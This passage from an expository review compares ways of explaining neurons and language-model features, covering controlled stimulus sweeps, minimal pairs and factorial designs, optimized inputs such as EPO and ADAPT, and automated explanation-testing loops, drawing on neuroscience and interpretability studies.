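2. Multiply the filters' outputs in pairs and average each product over the whole image. These averages record, for example, how strongly coarse and fine detail occur in the same places.
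3. Start with random noise and adjust it until its averages match the photograph's.

The result is a "naturalistic" texture, with lines and edges like those of the original in a new arrangement. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* explains that starting from different noise gives a different image with the same statistics. An experimenter can therefore check whether a cell responds to the statistics rather than one particular arrangement. For comparison, the researchers make "spectrally matched noise", which has the same amount of detail at every angle and scale but lacks the alignment that forms edges.

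On average, V1 cells fire equally to the two kinds of image, while V2 cells fire more to the naturalistic textures. When tested with bars and gratings, V2 cells look much like V1 cells with larger receptive fields. Experiments with these simple stimuli had therefore not revealed a major difference between the two areas, as Felsen and Dan would have predicted, but it took a designed comparison to identify that difference.

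Ziemba and colleagues then combined the textures with a size sweep in 42 V2 cells. They widened the opening through which the texture appeared without rescaling the texture, so the image in the middle of the receptive field stayed the same. For each cell, they subtracted the response to noise from the response to the naturalistic texture and divided by the sum of the two. This index averaged 0.08 (a response about 17% larger to the naturalistic texture than to noise) when the patch matched the receptive field and 0.18 (about 44% larger) at the largest sizes. Because testing all 32 textures would have taken more than six hours per cell, the researchers chose between one and six for each cell, according to how strongly its responses to them differed from its responses to noise. The averages therefore probably overstate the effect for textures in general.

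The finding about V1 also has limits. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* notes that V1 cells do distinguish the textures from noise later in their response, possibly because of signals returning from V2. It also found larger differences in its model cells than earlier recordings had, and suggests this may be because it used 97 kinds of texture instead of 15.

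*Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations* (Norman-Haignere and McDermott, 2018) turned this approach into a general test for models. A standard model of hearing, in which filters detect how quickly a sound's energy varies over time and across frequencies, predicted brain responses to natural sounds fairly well throughout the auditory cortex. This suggested that all of the auditory cortex might work in a similar way, but because speech has a typical rhythm, the filters could also predict the activity of a region that responded to some other property of speech.

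Suppose the model is right, and the response $v$ of one small region of the brain is a weighted sum of the filters' average outputs $a_k$:

$$v = \sum_k z_k\,a_k$$

If two sounds have the same value for every $a_k$, the model predicts the same $v$ for both, whatever the weights $z_k$ are. The researchers therefore didn't need to estimate the weights, the step where correlations in natural stimuli cause problems. For each of 36 natural sounds, they adjusted noise until it matched the sound on all the filters. Many of the resulting sounds were clearly unnatural and lacked the phonemes or melodies of the originals.

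Volunteers listened to both sets in a brain scanner. The researchers measured the difference between the responses on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as unrelated responses. In an example from the primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, the difference was 0.101, close to the 0.094 between two repeats of the same measurement. In an example outside the primary cortex, it was 0.729, against 0.082 for repeats. Regions selective for speech or music showed a similar gap between responses to the two sets. The gap had been much less clear when the researchers only compared the model's predictions with responses to natural sounds.

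This is some of the best evidence for controlled inputs, because it shows that a wrong model can look right on natural stimuli. The result also depends on the species. *Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex* reports a difference of 0.67 for an example outside the human primary cortex but only 0.13 for one in ferrets.

Shuffling the words in a passage is a crude but easy version of the test. The shuffled passage has the same words in the same numbers, so if a feature's activation changes, the feature does not respond only to which words the passage contains.

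### A parameter sweep in ordinary prose

The length of a line of text is almost as tidy a variable as the angle of a slit, which is rare in language. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks. The tokens it receives don't come with a character count, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the document's lines are and whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, does this.

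They removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at maximum widths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters. The resulting 28 versions contain the same words in the same order, but a given word might come 12 characters into its line in one version and 90 in another. In a natural corpus, a feature that activated early in lines might be responding to the position or to something common in short lines, such as poetry or code. Wording can't explain differences in a feature's activation across these 28 versions.

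The researchers then grouped tokens by the number of characters since the last line break and averaged each feature's activation in each group, which gave every feature a tuning curve. They had learned 10 million features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and ten of these had smooth curves that varied strongly with the character count. Each of the ten activates over its own range, such as roughly 35 to 55 characters for one and 45 to 65 for another, and usually two are active at once. The ranges get wider further along the line. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features with place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location.

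The researchers selected features with smooth curves, so the smoothness is not a finding. Dictionaries of other sizes also contained features with very similar curves, which is more telling. The researchers also examined the model's internal activity directly, averaging it at every count from 1 to 150 to get 150 lists of numbers. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variation among these lists. The averages form a twisting curve in those six dimensions, and the ten features mark points along it.

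To see whether the model used this curve, they edited it. One prompt has lines of up to 50 characters and stops 42 characters into a line, just before the word "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, so the model predicts a line break. Write $a$ for the model's activity at that point and $\mu_c$ for the average activity at a count of $c$. The researchers replaced $a$ with

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

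which removes what is typical of 42 characters and adds what is typical of $c$. Making this change in the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line. In another test, they deleted the six-dimensional part of the activity. This made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. Huang and colleagues had found no such effect for their neurons.

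Gurnee and colleagues had also seen dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks, but reading the texts that activated them didn't make the differences obvious. The features' roles became clear only after tests on the sweep's synthetic data. This closely matches what Rust and Movshon would expect, since exploration turned up the features but explaining them took a designed stimulus. Unlike gratings, though, the stimulus was real prose in which the experimenters controlled one property.

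### Sweeping two variables

Features that look alike when one variable is swept can differ when a second is varied too. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that all activate about 20 to 45 characters into a line. When they also sorted the tokens by line width, they found that one feature activates at every width, one mostly in documents with long lines, and one mostly when the end of the line is near. Later in the model, they found features that depend on both the space left in the line and the length of the next word, and activate only if the word is too long for the space.

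Arithmetic allows an even more complete test. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign. They plotted each feature's activations on a grid, with one number along each side. A feature that responds to the size of the first number appears as a stripe parallel to one side, and a feature for a particular sum appears as a diagonal line. One feature activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, as in 36 + 59. If it follows that rule exactly, it appears as 200 regularly spaced points.

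The grid covers every prompt of this form, so it describes the feature completely for these prompts but not for others. When the researchers looked at ordinary text, they found the same feature active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume's year, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Nobody would have included such a citation in a sweep. The researchers found an exact rule with controlled inputs, but they needed natural text to see how widely the model applied it.

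A sentence can also contain a variable of this kind. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to concepts such as "afraid" and "calm". To check that these didn't just respond to emotional words, they wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user says they have taken *x* milligrams of Tylenol for back pain. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, reports that activity along the "afraid" direction rises and activity along the "calm" direction falls as the dose becomes dangerous.

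The words stay the same throughout, so no emotional word can explain the change. But the directions might simply respond to larger numbers. A prompt in which a larger number is good news can test this, because fear should fall as the number rises if the directions respond to the situation instead. Like Brainard's lamp, the dose lets researchers change the situation an input describes while changing almost none of its text.

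### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

Most properties of text don't come in measurable degrees. For these, researchers can use a minimal pair, two texts that differ in one attribute and are otherwise as alike as possible. Linguists have long used such pairs to study grammar. "The keys are here" and "The keys is here" differ in one word, so a speaker who accepts only the first must be responding to the agreement between noun and verb. In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues published BLiMP, a collection of many thousands of these pairs, to test whether a language model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

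The same approach works for a model's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that parts of the model that normally attend to the last line break could also respond to something else as if it were one. In natural text, they had seen these parts attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. They put "@@" into the aluminum prompt, keeping the line the same length, and the model no longer predicted the line break as it had before. They then tried 180 two-character insertions to see whether any odd characters would do the same. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or used as separators. Without that comparison, the original pair would have shown only that inserting something changed the prediction.

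A contrast set applies this idea to a group of texts. Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in 2020 to test language models. Experts made small edits to existing test questions, usually edits that changed the correct answer. A model that relied on a superficial cue would often give the old answer to the new question. For a feature, the set should contain texts with the target attribute and near misses without it. If the explanation is "medical emergencies", for example, the near misses could include a routine check-up, an emergency landing and a nurse discussing a holiday.

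Brain imaging uses a similar comparison, called a functional localizer. The exact position of the brain's language areas varies between people, so researchers first show each person sentences and lists of made-up words, and select the places that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this method to language models. They selected the units that responded most selectively to sentences and found that switching them off damaged performance on language tests much more than switching off random units. The contrast is useful for finding language-related units but too broad to show what any one of them responds to. Sentences have familiar words, grammar and meaning, while lists of made-up words have none of these, so a unit could be responding to any of the three.

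### Measuring the difference

The simplest way to compare two sets of texts is to subtract a feature's average activation in one from its average in the other. Doing the same with the model's whole activation vector gives a new direction instead of a score for an existing feature. Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion directions this way. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, averaged its activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Using the same topics for every emotion keeps the topic from affecting the result much. Unrelated properties still sometimes influenced the directions. The researchers reduced this influence by removing from the directions the main ways in which the model's activity varied across emotionally neutral texts, though they thought some influence probably remained.

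A raw difference is hard to compare between features, because some have activations in the hundreds and others never exceed 1. Cohen's $d$ solves this by dividing the difference by the typical spread $s$ within the two sets:

$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{s}$$

If the scores in both sets follow a bell curve with the same spread, $d = 1$ means a random text from the higher set scores above a random text from the lower one about 76% of the time. At $d = 0$, this happens half the time.

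The result depends on which texts the researcher chose as well as on the feature. A model's responses have no noise, so the spread comes entirely from differences between the texts. If the researcher fills the sets with near-identical sentences from a template, $s$ shrinks and $d$ becomes very large, even for a feature that would barely distinguish the two kinds of text in a normal corpus.

Minimal pairs avoid part of this problem because the researcher can subtract within each pair. Suppose a feature's activations on three pairs, each on a different topic, are 9 and 7, 5 and 3, and 3 and 1 (invented numbers). The difference is 2 every time. If the researcher ignores the pairing and compares the two sets as a whole, $d$ is only about 0.65, because activations vary so much between topics. The differences within pairs show that the attribute has a consistent effect on these texts, while $d$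 shows that this effect is small compared with the effect of the topic.

### Separating two properties that occur together

A minimal pair can still change two things at once. "Could you please send the file?" and "Send the damn file" differ in politeness and also in the word "please". To separate the two, a researcher can write texts for all four combinations, which makes a 2 by 2 factorial design. Rude sentences with "please" are easy enough to write ("Will you please shut up and send the file"). Suppose a feature has these average activations, which are again invented:

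| | With "please" | Without "please" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polite | 8 | 1 |
| Rude | 7 | 0 |

Someone who compared only polite requests containing "please" with rude ones lacking it would find a difference of 8 and might credit all of it to politeness. The full table allows the researcher to calculate each effect while holding the other property still:

$$\text{effect of the word} = \frac{(8-1)+(7-0)}{2} = 7$$

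$$\text{effect of politeness} = \frac{(8-7)+(1-0)}{2} = 1$$

The design can also reveal that one property matters only when the other is present. If the feature responded only when both were present, the activations might be 8 for polite requests with "please" and 0 for everything else. The average effect of each property would then be 4, even though adding "please" would raise the activation by 8 in a polite request and by 0 in a rude one. This difference in the word's effect is called an interaction.

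Lee, Majaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex*, used a larger version of this design to study monkeys' visual areas. They showed naturalistic textures and matched noise at seven levels of contrast and measured the preference for textures with $d'$, which is the difference in mean response divided by the spread, much like Cohen's $d$. At full contrast, the average $d'$ was −0.07 in V1, 0.15 in V2 and 0.50 in V4, a later area. If responses follow bell curves with equal spread, the texture evokes the larger response only about 54% of the time when $d'$ is 0.15, and about 64% when it is 0.50.

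V2's preference for natural structure was much weaker than its response to contrast. In all 21 combinations where the noise had higher contrast than the texture, V2 responded more to the noise on average. V2 therefore prefers naturalistic textures only when their contrast is at least as high as the noise's. V4 responded more to the texture even in some cases where the noise had higher contrast. Testing only at full contrast would have revealed the preference in both areas, but not how easily contrast overrides it in V2.

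### Knowing what to vary

The main objection to controlled inputs is that the experimenter has to know which variable to control. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study, calling their approach straightforward for known continuous variables but difficult for concepts that are hard to put on a scale. They add that it takes a lot of researchers' time. Characters in a line are easy to count, but it is much less clear what a researcher should sweep for a feature that activates in passages about betrayal, or for one whose examples have nothing obvious in common.

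They had also made a false start that shows the problem. Before looking at features, they tried to find the counting mechanism by testing the model's activity for quantities they expected it to track. They didn't yet know to separate the length of the current line from the width of the document's lines, and they were looking for a single straight direction. The attempt went poorly, and they made progress only after getting ideas for what to measure from the features, which researchers learn from natural text without choosing variables in advance.

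Language models at least let researchers test many candidate variables quickly. Ziemba and colleagues needed about an hour and a half per cell to measure their size curves. With 20 yes-or-no properties, a full factorial design has about a million combinations. At 20 tokens each, that is 21 million tokens, only about twice what Paulo and colleagues ran through their model to collect examples. Recording the responses is feasible, but someone still has to write a sensible sentence for each combination, and many combinations (a polite threat in legal French, for instance) are strange enough that the model may process them unusually.

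A bigger experiment doesn't help if the real cause isn't one of the properties the researcher chose to vary. For example, a researcher might vary politeness, length and formality but put "please" in every polite sentence. The results could be clean, and the researcher could still conclude that the feature responds to politeness when it actually responds to the word "please". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that better automatic labels, from AI agents that can investigate a feature over several steps, would speed up work like theirs.

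## The case for inputs optimized to drive a feature

A controlled experiment tests only the properties that someone thought to vary, and a corpus search finds only texts that someone has already written. Optimization can find inputs that both methods would miss, because it uses the feature's responses to decide what to try next. The researcher starts with almost any input, makes changes, keeps those that raise the response, and repeats until no change raises it further.

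It is hard to guess what even a single brain cell responds to. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, most cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no meaning in common. One cell might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. It isn't obvious which property a researcher should vary to explain that cell, but the researcher can start searching for images that drive it strongly without knowing the property.

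### Searching with a cell's responses

*Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013) reviews the ways neuroscientists have searched for stimuli that make a cell fire more. One early method, which researchers tried on frogs, makes small random changes to an image, correlates them with changes in the cell's firing, and adjusts the image in the direction that increased firing. This is a form of hill climbing, so it can stop at an image that drives the cell more than any slight variation would, even when a different image would drive it much more.

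Genetic algorithms reduce this risk by searching from many places at once:

1. Show the cell a varied set of stimuli.
2. Keep each stimulus with a probability proportional to the firing it caused.
3. Combine the survivors' properties at random and add small mutations.
4. Show the new set and repeat.

Connor and colleagues used this method to find three-dimensional shapes that drove cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area. There were far too many possible shapes to test systematically, and most had no effect on the cells, but separate runs of the search still reached consistent results. The researchers also tested enough different shapes along the way to fit models that predicted the cells' responses to new ones, which they could not have done with only the single best shape.

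A search also needs limits. Many cells fire more whenever contrast rises, so an unrestricted search may do little more than turn up the contrast. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the stimulus's total energy:

$$\sum_i x_i^2 = E$$

where $x_i$ is how far pixel $i$ differs from grey.

Even then, there may be no single best stimulus. A complex cell responds equally wherever the stripes of a grating fall, so its best stimuli form a ridge, and a search returns only one point on it. DiMattina and Zhang also describe saddles, where the same stimulus is a peak along one dimension and a valley along another. So a researcher who has found a strong stimulus still has to test similar stimuli.

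Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, developed a way to optimize images to drive a neuron and tested it on artificial neurons in image networks. Although gradients were available, they used only the neurons' responses so that the method could later work on brains. Their program generated a cloud of candidate images around a starting point, measured the responses, and moved and reshaped the cloud towards the better candidates.

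Once they had the best image, they searched at each of five fixed distances from it for the images that produced the highest and lowest responses. The high-response images show which changes affect the response least, and the low-response images show which affect it most. For a neuron tuned to stripes at 45 degrees, shifting the stripes sideways might leave the response high, while rotating them would reduce it.

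The method needs many measurements. Tsai and Cox allowed 100 per pixel to find the best image and 20 per pixel for each of ten later searches, for a total of 300 per pixel. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, one run would take about 307,000 measurements, or more than three days of continuous recording at one per second.

### Generators and fitted models

Searching a smaller space than that of all pixels can reduce the number of measurements needed. Ponce and colleagues (2019) evolved images for cells in monkeys using a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. The genetic algorithm changes the list, the generator draws the picture, and the cell's firing determines which lists the algorithm keeps. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated this method on artificial neurons because a systematic evaluation on real ones would have taken far too many experiments.

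Searching with an image generator is a compromise between using only natural images and allowing arbitrary ones. The generator in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* had learned to recreate photographs from the activity of an image-recognition network. It can also produce combinations of contours, colours and textures that don't resemble any particular object. The search can therefore go beyond photographs, but only to images the generator can produce.

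Researchers can also fit a network to a cell's recorded responses, then search for the image with the highest predicted response. Such a network is often called a digital twin. Researchers can test millions of images on the twin, far more than they could on a real cell, and use its gradients to guide the search. In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues did this with monkey cells, and Walker and colleagues did it with mouse cells. Both teams then tested the resulting images on real cells. This test is essential because a search for the highest predicted response will also find images for which the prediction is far too high.

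### Sentences that drive the language network

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, applied the same idea to sentences. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers averaged the response across the language areas of the left hemisphere and fitted a linear model to predict this average from GPT2-XL's internal activity. On sentences not used to fit the linear model, its predictions correlated with the responses at 0.38, and noise in the responses limited any model to about 0.56.

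They then ran the model on about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts and chose the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. The high group included "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the low group included "We were sitting on the couch". New participants read both groups along with ordinary sentences. In a separate test, the researchers used gradients to edit random sentences instead of choosing existing ones.

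| Test | People | Sentences meant to drive the network | Sentences meant to suppress it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen sentences, mixed together | 3 | 85.7% above ordinary sentences | 97.5% below |
| Chosen sentences, in separate blocks | 4 | 12.9% above | 56.6% below |
| Sentences edited by gradient | 2 | 57% above | no suppression |

The chosen sentences worked in both designs, in people whose data were not used to fit the model. The size of the effect is much less certain because it varied so much between designs. The edited sentences probably failed to suppress the response because many resembled lists of words, which the model had not been trained on.

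The successful sentences also helped show what the network responds to. Among the 1,000 ordinary sentences, the response was higher when GPT2-XL gave the sentence a lower probability (a correlation of −0.30 with log probability). Many of the driving sentences are odd or ungrammatical, and ordinary text contains few like them, so optimization let the researchers measure this relationship over a wider range. But they measured the average response of a whole brain network, which is a much broader target than one feature.

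### Why text is harder to optimize

A program can brighten a pixel by 1% and see whether the response rises, but words can't be changed in such small steps. Researchers can calculate how the activation would change if they slightly altered a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. However, almost every list of numbers near a token's embedding corresponds to no token.

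The usual solution is to treat the activation as a straight line between one token and another. Let $f(t)$ be the feature's activation on text $t$, and let $t'$ be the same text with token $t_i$ replaced by $w$. If $e_w$ and $e_{t_i}$ are the two embeddings, then

$$f(t') - f(t) \approx (e_w - e_{t_i})^{T}\,\nabla_{e_{t_i}} f(t)$$

The gradient gives the slope of the feature's activation in each direction. Calculating it once is enough to estimate how every possible swap of a single token would change the activation. For a text of 12 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 600,000 swaps.

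The estimate can be badly wrong because tokens are far apart. Suppose an embedding were a single number $x$ and the activation were $x(4-x)$. A token at $x=1$ has an activation of 3 and a slope of 2. For a token at $x=2$, the estimated rise is 2 and the real rise is 1. For a token at $x=4$, the estimated rise is 6, but the activation falls to 0. Researchers therefore use the estimate only to make a shortlist, then run the model on the shortlisted texts to measure the real activations.

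Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested how much the shortlist helps by sampling swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates. Swaps near the bottom of the list improved the activation almost as often as those near the top, though the largest improvements tended to come from the top. Swaps that were likely under the language model also included many improvements that the gradient had ranked poorly.

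### Keeping the text readable

A search that cares only about activation usually produces gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, addressed this by subtracting a penalty for improbable text:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to fluency.

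Two of their results for one neuron show the effect. A prompt ending in "so for example" produced an activation of 7.34 and had a cross-entropy of 3.48. A garbled prompt ending in "example," produced an activation of 10.16 and had a cross-entropy of 8.16. The garbled prompt scores higher with $\lambda = 0.1$ (9.34 to 6.99), but the readable one scores higher with $\lambda = 1$ (3.86 to 2.00).

Thompson and colleagues couldn't tell in advance which $\lambda$ would suit a given neuron, so they used eight values at once. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), extends a technique that Zou and colleagues had developed to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training. It works as follows:

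1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. Use the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens for each position in each prompt.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token swapped for a shortlisted one.
4. Run the model on all the copies and keep the best one for each value of $\lambda$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 300 times, occasionally discarding all but one prompt to escape from dead ends.

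An optimization run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. Scanning a large corpus takes much more computation, but a single scan covers thousands of features, so optimization saves computation only when a researcher wants to examine a few.

### What optimized text has found

The neuron described above, from the model Pythia-12B, responds to phrases that introduce examples. Optimized inputs also activated it with "ejemplo", the misspelling "exmaple" and, very strongly, odd combinations such as "ie example, if". Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron detects several phrases and responds more when more of them are present. Corpus examples could have revealed the main topic but probably not the response to combinations, because people rarely write "i.e." and "for example" together.

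Search results for the same neuron also depended heavily on luck. Across 60 runs from different random prompts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. A single run might therefore have missed the neuron's response to phrases about examples.

Later methods are better at finding strong activations. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested EPO on 205 SAE features, counting only results whose cross-entropy was in the range of human writing. EPO's text activated the feature more than the strongest corpus example for 95% of the features. A variant that froze the tokens that contributed most and had another model fill in the rest beat ordinary EPO on 60% of the features.

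The search showed that one feature's published description was misleading and that the feature mostly activated on the number "1". When GPT-4o used the description and corpus examples to write a prompt for the feature, the prompt didn't activate it strongly, but the optimized texts did. Another feature's corpus examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but optimized texts about famous people from the past activated it more. Graham and colleagues don't report how common such cases are.

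Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to keep the search from getting stuck. It builds its starting prompts one token at a time, keeps several separate groups of them, and then mixes token swaps chosen by gradient with swaps to which the model assigns high probability. ADAPT found a higher activation than EPO for 79% of 486 features in Gemma 2 2B.

The newest approach trains a model to write the text, so that each new feature no longer needs its own search. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, started from a copy of Qwen3.6-27B and gave it a direction $v$ from the original model's internal activity. The copy writes a text $x$, and the original model reads it. The score is

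$$s(v,x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x))$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the original model's activity at token $t$. The cosine is 1 if the activity points exactly along $v$ and 0 if the two are unrelated. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring texts more likely. No one has to label anything, and anyone can check a text by running the original model on it.

The researchers tested the trained writer on 512 SAE features that it had not seen in training. With eight texts per feature, it activated 89% of them, and for 31% its text activated the feature more strongly than any passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens. For 6.5%, none of 64 texts activated the feature. The writer failed on 29% of features for lists and tables but on 0.1% of those for topics. A language model that had read corpus examples could write new text that activated the features the writer failed on. De Schamphelaere and colleagues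 suspect that the direction alone doesn't contain enough information about the context these features need.

### Do optimized inputs explain ordinary ones?

A high activation shows that the search worked, but a researcher usually wants to know how the feature responds to ordinary inputs. People who study image networks have argued about this for years in discussions of "feature visualization", which means optimizing an image to activate an artificial neuron and looking at the result.

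Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether optimized images help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that produced its lowest activations, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With optimized images, ten participants were right 82% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs instead of optimized images, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. The gap was larger in a second experiment, where 23 people were right 72% of the time with optimized images and 91% with photographs.

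Photographs had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues argue that this is the right test, because people mainly want to explain how networks handle natural inputs. They also used only the most and least activating photographs as test images, so the results don't show how well either kind of example works for moderate activations.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that optimized images can be completely misleading. They added a small circuit to an image network to detect whether the input was a photograph or an image from an optimization run. With photographs, one unit responded to feathers as before. During optimization, the circuit instead fed that unit a signal that responds to donuts, so the search produced a donut. When they did this to the network's whole last layer, its accuracy on photographs fell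 only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

This was deliberate sabotage, so they also examined an ordinary network. If an optimized image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for optimized images were no more similar to those for photographs of the right class than to those for photographs of other classes. Their similarity to the right class rose only in the last third. This result covers one network and one way of making the images, but it suggests that an optimized image can activate a unit through different earlier units than a photograph does.

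Geirhos and colleagues also proved that you can learn very little about the rest of a function from its highest and lowest points. For example, an image might have two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a value from 0 to 1. If one unit's response is $3x_1 + x_2$ and another's is $x_1 + 3x_2$, both have their maximum of 4 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0). But at (1, 0), the first unit's response is 3, which is nearer its maximum, and the second's is 1, which is nearer its minimum.

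The best image depends on the limits set on the search. If the experimenter fixes the total energy at 1 instead, the best image is about (0.95, 0.32) for the first unit and (0.32, 0.95) for the second, and the experimenter can infer the weights from these images. But this inference requires already knowing that the unit computes a weighted sum. For an unknown network, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to explore and suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

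The trained writer provides the closest comparison for text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe SAE features from either optimized texts or corpus passages, then tested the descriptions on new corpus passages. Descriptions based on corpus passages matched 71% of the passages that activated the feature, while those based on optimized texts matched only 38%. The descriptions based on optimized texts also produced fewer false positives, so they were more often too narrow than wrong.

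Optimized texts did much better at a different task. The researchers built directions from texts with and without a known concept, then asked a language model to identify the concept from ten options. It was right for 96% of the directions after reading eight optimized texts, but for only 61% after reading the eight best corpus passages. Optimized texts seem to be good at showing the general idea of what a feature responds to, which is enough to pick from ten options. They seem to be poor at showing the limits of what it responds to, which a reader also needs to know to predict activations.

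### Three possible improvements

Supporters of optimization can try to make the inputs more natural. Borowski and colleagues already used optimized images with such constraints in their experiment, and photographs still worked better. Feature accentuation goes further by starting from a natural image and changing it only a little. For text, the obvious constraint is fluency, but Cardoso and colleagues found that stronger fluency penalties made it harder to reach high activations. Three raters also judged how clearly optimized prompts showed each of 60 features' known pattern. A fluency penalty made no significant difference, and prompts with higher activations were usually clearer, even without a penalty. The trained writer's texts are about as fluent as ordinary web text, so gibberish can't explain why descriptions from them are narrow.

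Variety is a more promising target. A single optimum can't show the rest of a ridge, so researchers have made optimized images more informative by searching for several that differ from each other. Thompson and colleagues left the same approach for text to future work. ADAPT's separate groups can return different examples for the same feature, although Cardoso and colleagues introduced them mainly to keep the search from getting stuck. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that eight of their writer's texts had as much variety as 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for corpus passages. Choosing a more varied selection from 64 texts did not close the gap in the descriptions, perhaps because training rewards only the best match and so leaves little variety to choose from. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest adding variety to the reward, which would test this explanation.

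Researchers can also search for inputs that minimize the response. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people tended to do better when they saw the least activating images as well as the most activating ones. But just minimizing an SAE feature is pointless because its activation is already zero on almost every text. It would be more useful to start with a text that activates the feature and look for the smallest change that stops the activation, much as Tsai and Cox looked for the lowest response at a fixed distance from the best image.

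Thompson and colleagues did this for single tokens. At each position in an optimized prompt, they tried 32 replacements and recorded how far the activation fell with the best and worst ones. The exact token matters if even the best replacement lowers the activation sharply, but if only some replacements do, the neuron also responds to alternatives. For SAE features, Graham and colleagues' method, ADAPT and the trained writer all search only for higher activations. A search for slightly longer edits that keep the text fluent but silence the feature would produce the near misses that a contrast set needs.

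## The case for writing new inputs to test an explanation

An optimization run needs only the feature's activation, and any explanation comes afterwards. Researchers can also start with an explanation and test it on new inputs. If the explanation is "polite requests", the feature should activate on new polite requests and stay inactive on rude ones. A language model can write dozens of both in seconds, and researchers can run them through the model under study to check the prediction.

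Supporters of this approach treat an explanation as a hypothesis and try to prove it wrong. They can't do this with the excerpts that suggested the explanation, because the explainer worded it to fit them. Other excerpts from the same corpus are a better test, but a writer can also produce combinations that are rare in the corpus, such as polite requests without "please".

*Automating interpretability with agents* describes a hand check of explanations for 50 features from an SAE for Gemma-2. The explanations came from delphi, the pipeline that Paulo and colleagues introduced, and 38% of them failed in this small sample. Some were too broad or too narrow, some described the input when the feature was about what the model would output next, and some were simply wrong.

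### A loop of writing and measuring

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, automated the whole cycle of proposing an explanation, testing it and revising it. GPT-5 does all the reading and writing:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten corpus texts that activate the feature most and proposes four explanations.
2. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature strongly if the explanation is right.
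3. The model under study reads the text, and the software records the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 compares the activation with the prediction. It can accept the explanation, reject it after repeated failures, or refine it if the prediction was partly right. If the result contradicts the prediction, it can also keep the explanation for now and write a different text to find out why.
5. The cycle repeats until GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every explanation or has run out of turns. It then combines the accepted explanations into one description.

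Only the third step is independent of GPT-5's judgement. Without it, the loop would just be a model reviewing its own work.

One feature in the model Qwen3-4b had been described as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". But texts containing "won't" and "don't" didn't activate it, and the loop narrowed the explanation to the ending of "can't". Another feature, in Gemma-2-2b, responded to code that uses "locks" to coordinate tasks running at the same time. In the loop's tests, it responded to such code in Python, C++ and Java, but not to the sentence "He turned the lock on the door."

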